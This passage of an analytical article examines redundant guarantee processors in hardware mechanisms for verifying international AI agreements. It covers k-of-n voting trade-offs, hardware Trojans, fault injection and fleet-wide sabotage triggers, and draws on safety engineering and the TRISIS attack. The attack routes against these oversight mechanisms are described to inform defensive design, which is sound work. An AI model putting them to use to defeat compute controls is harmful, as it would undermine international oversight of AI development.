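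Each state thus controls what it worries about, so the inspectors do not have to fear a backdoor that falsifies the result, and the inspected state can keep a backdoor from leaking its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for similar infrastructure but describes mutually trusted computing as "a tall order". It also argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

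Baker and colleagues mention redundancy for such computers as well. An inspecting state could repeat a calculation on devices from different suppliers "to detect uncoordinated backdoor activation".

They also recommend redundancy across verification methods. Their six layers include security features in the accelerators, separate devices attached to them, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. These methods have less in common than two processors do, so a single flaw is less likely to defeat them all. For example, a state that secretly altered two guarantee processors would need engineers and factory staff, any of whom might reveal it.

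### From proposal to hardware

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set a goal of producing convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the necessary technologies between 2 and 6 on the standard nine-point technology readiness scale and called for all of them to reach at least 7. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, and that a further $2–10 million was expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general.

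The first prototypes tested other parts of the idea. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a device built from ordinary components for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption in fine detail. In these reports, redundant guarantee processors remain an option for future designers. The reports do not include a circuit for comparing the processors' outputs or a test of processors from rival manufacturers.

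Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that a version built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, counting from when the manufacturer started work. Devices added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years.

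Add-on devices would also make redundancy easier, since each state could supply its own. For example, one tray of NVIDIA's NVL72 system has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be free for guarantee processors. But a processor in such a slot is not on the main data path, so a skilled attacker could feed the same false readings to every processor, and majority voting would not detect them. Replacing the chip that connects the accelerator to the network would put the checks on that path, but would require redesigning a much faster component.

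## How extra processors create new chances for sabotage

Buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers makes it harder for any one manufacturer to approve a forbidden training run. Petrie and Aarne warn in the footnote to this proposal that it may also raise the risk of someone using a single compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. Each extra processor brings the work of another manufacturer's staff and suppliers into the device.

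In an appendix on threats, Petrie and Aarne describe two forms of sabotage. A backdoor could openly disrupt the accelerators when it receives a signal or a timer runs out. It could also cause unpredictable errors that slow down AI development without looking like an attack. They compare this to Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

Occasional errors would be hard to notice because large training runs already fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators. The run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. One more interruption a day would have raised the total by only 12%. If a failure in any accelerator interrupts the run, a Trojan could cause that extra daily interruption by stopping each accelerator once every 44 years on average.

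### How many processors an attacker needs

Suppose that an action, such as switching on the accelerator or signing a report, goes ahead only if at least k of n processors approve it. The number of processors an attacker must control depends on the goal:

- forcing a wrong approval takes k processors, because the uncompromised ones refuse;
- blocking a rightful approval takes n − k + 1, because only k − 1 are then left to approve it;
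- leaking a secret that every processor can read takes one.

When approval requires k votes from n processors, the number of processors an attacker must compromise to force an approval and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1. Each added processor therefore makes only one of these attacks harder, and the choice of k determines which. With two processors that must agree, an attacker needs both to force an approval but still needs only one to block it, and can now target either.

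When an action needs approval from k of n processors, k must be at least 2 so that one compromised processor cannot force an approval, and at most n − 1 so that it cannot block one. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3, so two-of-three voting is the smallest arrangement that withstands both attacks by a single processor. Withstanding both attacks by f compromised processors takes 2f + 1 processors, the same number that Schneider gives for voting on outputs.

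Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, warn that a higher threshold does not always mean more security. They recommend stating separate thresholds for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In one of their examples, joint random number generation needs only one sound contributor. But if the device requires a number from every contributor, any one of them can stop it by refusing to supply one.

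### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose each processor has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. This figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. The table gives the chance that enough processors are compromised to carry out each attack.

| Processors that must approve | Wrong approval | Blocking | Leak by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
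| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05% | 1.40% | 18.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 22.6% |

For two of three, the calculation is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 for exactly two compromised processors, plus 0.05³ for all three.

Replacing one processor with two that must agree makes a wrong approval 20 times less likely but almost doubles the chance of blocking. Adding a third processor and using majority voting makes both wrong approvals and blocking much less likely than with a single processor. Requiring three of four processors to agree, instead of two of three, lowers the risk of a wrong approval further but nearly doubles the risk of blocking. Each added processor also raises the risk of a leak. Splitting a secret key among the processors, as in Myst, protects only the key.

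The figures for two of three are the same for both attacks, but only forcing a wrong approval requires two matching wrong outputs. Two saboteurs unaware of each other could therefore block a rightful approval if their Trojans happened to be active at the same time.

Shared causes raise these risks. If 0.5 percentage points of the 5% come from a cause that compromises every processor at once (a beta factor of 10%), the risk of a wrong approval rises from 0.73% to about 1.1% under two-of-three voting, and from 0.05% to about 0.5% under three-of-four voting.

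### False shutdowns in safety engineering

Engineers met the same trade-off in safety systems for industrial plants. These systems monitor for dangers such as excessive pressure and shut the process down if they detect one. They can fail by not acting when they should or by acting when they should not. Lundteigen and Rausand call the second kind a spurious trip in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

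Safety engineers write "1oo2" for "one out of two". The votes they count are votes to shut down:

- under 1oo2, either of two units can shut the process down;
- under 2oo2, both units must call for a shutdown;
- under 2oo3, at least two of three units must call for it.

*Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) notes that the 2oo3 arrangement is the same as TMR. The other two arrangements are easy to confuse with rules for approval. If two guarantee processors must both approve an action, either can stop it, so they form a 1oo2 system for stopping the device.

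*Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives standard approximations for the chance that a system fails to act when needed. These assume that the units are identical and fail independently. In the table below, λ is the rate at which a unit develops a hidden dangerous fault, and τ is the time between tests that would reveal it. The formulas for spurious trips follow from Lundteigen and Rausand, where s is the rate at which one unit wrongly calls for a shutdown and r is the time needed to repair the unit.

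The example assumes that each unit has one dangerous fault per million hours and one false call per 100,000 hours, that tests are yearly, and that repairs take a day.

| Voting for shutdown | Chance of failing to act | Example | Rate of spurious trips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 0.44% | s | one in 11 years |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.003% | 2s | one in 6 years |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 0.88% | 2s²r | one in 24,000 years |
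| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 0.008% | 6s²r | one in 7,900 years |

A 2oo3 system is three times as likely as a 1oo2 system to fail when needed, because it has three pairs of units that can fail instead of one pair. The fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), which add repair times and shared causes, give the same ratio for independent failures. In return, 2oo3 almost eliminates spurious trips in this example, though shared causes again limit the benefit. If 5% of false calls affected all three units at once, a spurious trip would occur about once in 220 years.

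Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) gives an example with a less reliable system. Replacing one unit with a 1oo2 pair cuts the chance of failing when needed from 3.3% to 0.14%, but doubles the rate of spurious trips.

IEC 61508 classifies spurious trips (unnecessary shutdowns) as safe failures because they leave the equipment in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand list reasons to avoid them anyway. Spurious trips interrupt production, stress equipment, and expose people to the hazards of restarting a plant. Repeated false alarms also make operators lose confidence in the system. An unnecessary activation can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving.

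The formulas cannot predict how often a saboteur will stop a device. The very low rates for 2oo2 and 2oo3 depend on a second unit seldom failing during the day it takes to repair the first, but an attacker with a Trojan in two units can trigger both at once.

### The attack on a voting safety controller

In 2017, attackers used malware known as TRISIS or Triton to target the safety system of a plant in the Middle East. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) analyses this malware. The plant used a Schneider Electric Triconex controller, whose three processor modules run the same logic and vote in every cycle. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service.

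The attackers got into an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, some controllers then shut the plant down because the application code in their redundant processing units failed a validation check. The security company FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

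The check protected the plant by shutting it down, so an attacker who wanted a shutdown would only have needed to make the check fail. Dragos considers shutdown the easiest and most likely result of an attack on a safety system. Causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the plant, but almost any noticeable change can make operators doubt the safety system and halt work until they have investigated.

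Voting offered little protection against the malicious logic itself, because all three modules would run it. The controller's physical key switch was a simpler protection, but someone had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. If it had been set to "run", the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes to the logic.

### More suppliers, firmware and keys

The calculation for guarantee processors assumes each has the same chance of being compromised, no matter how many are used. But a buyer who needs three independent makers may have to accept a less trustworthy one. Suppose the best available processor has a 1% chance of being compromised. If requiring three makers raises the average chance to about 6%, two-of-three voting is no safer against a wrong approval than the best processor alone.

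Each processor may also have its own start-up code, update tools and signing keys. An attacker who steals one maker's signing key could install malicious firmware on that maker's processor in every device. If the processors instead accept updates signed with the same keys, an attacker who steals enough of those keys can install malicious firmware on all the processors at once.

Brandão and colleagues describe this general problem for cryptographic keys. Splitting a key gives attackers more components to try, and if the device tolerates only a few compromised ones, it may be easier to attack than a conventional device. They also describe the opposite case, in which several weaker components can be safer than one strong one, for example if they are easier to patch.

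### Interference between processors

A compromised processor in the same casing as the others may be able to do more than vote. It might overload the shared power supply, disturb a common clock, or hold a shared data line at one value so that the other processors can't use it. Any of these would let a single compromised processor stop a two-of-three device, which would raise the chance of blocking from 0.73% to 14.3%, the same as under a unanimous rule.

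Interference could also make a chip approve something it should reject. Petrie and Aarne describe a form of fault injection that disturbs a chip's power supply just as the chip checks a signature, so that the chip accepts unauthorised firmware. A malicious processor that shares a power supply with the others might be able to attempt this from inside the enclosure, where sensors for drilling or cutting would not detect it.

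Brandão and colleagues point out that a network between components, which a single-component device would not need, gives attackers something new to exploit. A compromised processor could flood its neighbours with messages, or send a malformed message that exploits a flaw in their software.

Designers can give each processor its own clock and a current-limited power supply, and connect it to the voter through a one-way link instead of a shared data line. These measures add components, and some of these, such as the circuits that divide the power, become part of the trusted computing base.

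### One trigger for a whole fleet

The figures in the table apply to one device, but a Trojan in a manufacturer's design is in every device that contains that manufacturer's processors. A 5% chance that a manufacturer is malicious is therefore very different from a 5% chance that a particular chip is faulty.

Suppose a state owns 100,000 accelerators, each with one processor from maker A and one from maker B, and both must approve. If 5% of each maker's chips were compromised at random, an attacker could stop about 9,750 accelerators. If instead each maker has a 5% chance of having altered all its chips, an attacker has a 9.75% chance of being able to stop all 100,000 and otherwise can stop none. The average number lost is the same in both cases, but in a crisis a state could cope with losing a tenth of its accelerators far more easily than with losing all of them.

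A timer or a coded message inside a routine update can set off all the Trojans on the same date. In the two-bloc design that locks down when outputs differ, either bloc could stop the other's whole fleet this way. If its own devices contained the same Trojan, it would have to keep the trigger from reaching them, or they would stop too.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two measures against compromised batches. An international body could assign devices to customers at random, so that nobody could direct a bad batch to a chosen target. It could also test one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, which would give a 63% chance of testing at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. Random assignment does not help if every chip from a maker contains the Trojan. Sampling is then certain to include altered chips, but it helps only if the inspectors can recognise the alteration.

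Two-of-three voting keeps the fleet working when one maker triggers its Trojans. But every device then depends on both of its remaining processors, and many devices may soon need new parts.

Buyers could also use different combinations of makers in different devices. Five makers allow ten possible sets of three. If two makers colluded, they would have a majority in only three of the ten sets, or 30% of the devices, instead of all of them. But using more makers also raises the chance that at least two are compromised. If each maker has a 5% chance of being compromised, that chance is about 2.3% with five makers, compared with 0.73% with three. This arrangement therefore makes a total shutdown less likely but a partial one more likely.

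### What to do after a disagreement

When one of three processors disagrees, the device can take it out of service, as the Triconex controller does. This makes sense after a random fault, because if a second processor failed later, the two faulty ones could outvote the good one. But the two remaining processors still have to agree, so the device now has the risks listed in the two-of-two row. If they disagree, neither has a majority and the device is deadlocked.

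Letting either of the remaining processors approve an action would avoid the deadlock, but one compromised processor could then approve anything.

Leaving the faulty unit connected has similar effects. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that a 2oo3 system with a broken unit becomes 1oo2 or 2oo2, depending on how the unit failed. If the unit always votes for a shutdown, only one of the other two has to agree, but if it never does, both of the others must vote for a shutdown to trigger it. A compromised guarantee processor could switch between these behaviours whenever the attacker chose.

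Automatic removal also lets an attacker get rid of an honest processor. Suppose processor C is malicious and can disturb B's power supply. If C makes B give one wrong answer, A and C outvote B, and the device removes B. C can then stop the device by disagreeing with A, even though blocking it was supposed to take two compromised processors.

Designers can have the system remove a processor only after repeated disagreements and readmit it if it passes a test. These rules help keep honest processors in the group after brief disturbances. They also let a malicious processor stay by disagreeing too rarely to trigger removal. Its votes do no harm as long as the other two processors agree, but it can still join another processor in a later attack.

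### Different thresholds for different actions

A device can use different approval rules for different actions. Petrie and Aarne propose this for updates. Replacing the whole system might need signatures from a large majority of the authorised parties, while changing a setting within a fixed range could need fewer. Designers could apply the same principle to the processors' votes.

The most dangerous action to leave to one processor is permanently disabling the accelerator, which some flexHEG designs do in response to tampering. In the earlier example, an attacker would have a 14.3% chance of being able to destroy the accelerator if any one of the three processors could trigger this, and a 0.01% chance if all three had to agree.

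If the vote must be unanimous, one compromised processor could prevent the device from defending itself. An attacker might also disable one processor during a break-in before the vote takes place. Some attacks require a response within about a thousandth of a second, so the vote has to be fast.

One compromise is to let any processor lock the device temporarily, but require two or three to disable it permanently. The lock would stop computation and make the keys inaccessible until an inspector had checked the enclosure. A malicious processor could still cause repeated delays, so the device might ignore any processor that had raised several false alarms. However, an attacker who could provoke false alarms from an honest processor could then break in once the device had started ignoring it.

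### Spare processors

A device can keep a fourth processor inside the enclosure as a spare, to replace any processor it removes from the vote. This restores two-of-three voting without anyone opening the casing, which is particularly useful in a secure enclosure, where maintenance can serve as a cover for tampering.

An unpowered spare cannot read data or vote, so it adds less risk than a fourth active processor. It does not help if two active processors attack at the same time, since they can already block the device or force an approval. The spare should come from a fourth maker, because if a fleet-wide trigger disables processors from maker C, a spare from the same maker may contain the same Trojan.

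Brandão and colleagues also suggest replacing components at regular intervals, since some attacks leave no sign. Owners can take out one component at a time for inspection while the others keep the service running. A two-of-three device then needs both remaining processors until the third returns.

### Limiting what a disagreement can trigger

When processors disagree, the device could refuse only the disputed action or fall back to a restricted mode that allows small computations but not large training runs, rather than stop the accelerator. FlexHEG has a fallback of this kind in the basic rules that owners could always return to. In Petrie and Aarne's version, these rules would slow the accelerator down.

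The restrictions are hard to choose. If the fallback allows too little, causing a disagreement is almost as effective as stopping the device. If it allows too much, an owner who wants to break the rules can cause disagreements on purpose. Petrie and Aarne add that if someone finds a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback, nobody can fix it without the users' cooperation.

Another option is to let the device continue for a limited time under its last approved rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss this for updates that need every participating state's signature. If the current rules expire every few months, one state could hold all the devices hostage by refusing to sign new ones. They consider this especially dangerous if that state has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. They propose letting a majority extend the current rules. A state could misuse extensions to avoid stricter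 new rules, so they also consider technical measures against signing two conflicting versions.

Some people might want a veto, because AI development would then continue only with the consent of all the main parties. States that take this view might also accept a rule that processors must agree unanimously. But a state that openly refuses to sign an update takes responsibility for the refusal, whereas sabotage by a hidden Trojan can look like an ordinary chip failure.

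### Logs that identify the dissenter

Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors to have enough memory for months of logs, plus a small secure memory that can be used to detect changes to the rest. A log could record each disputed request, the time, the supply voltage and every processor's answer. If each processor signed its answer, the signature would show which processor sent it, and the others could not forge it.

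Such logs would show patterns that are invisible in one device. Suppose 100,000 devices each contain a processor from the same maker, and each processor gives a wrong answer by chance once in 100 years. The fleet would record about three errors a day. If a thousand of the processors disagreed with their neighbours within an hour, it would be very unlikely to be chance.

A design flaw could produce the same pattern, for example by making all the processors mishandle a particular date. Engineers would have to examine the chips to find out whether someone had planted the error, and even then the maker could blame a supplier.

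Logs can also help an inspector find out which processor was wrong in a device with only two. The inspector can rerun the recorded request on trusted hardware and compare the answers. This works only if the log contains every input that affected the answer, including the time and any random numbers. Those inputs may be confidential, so the owner may have to allow the test inside its own building and release only the name of the processor that gave the wrong answer.
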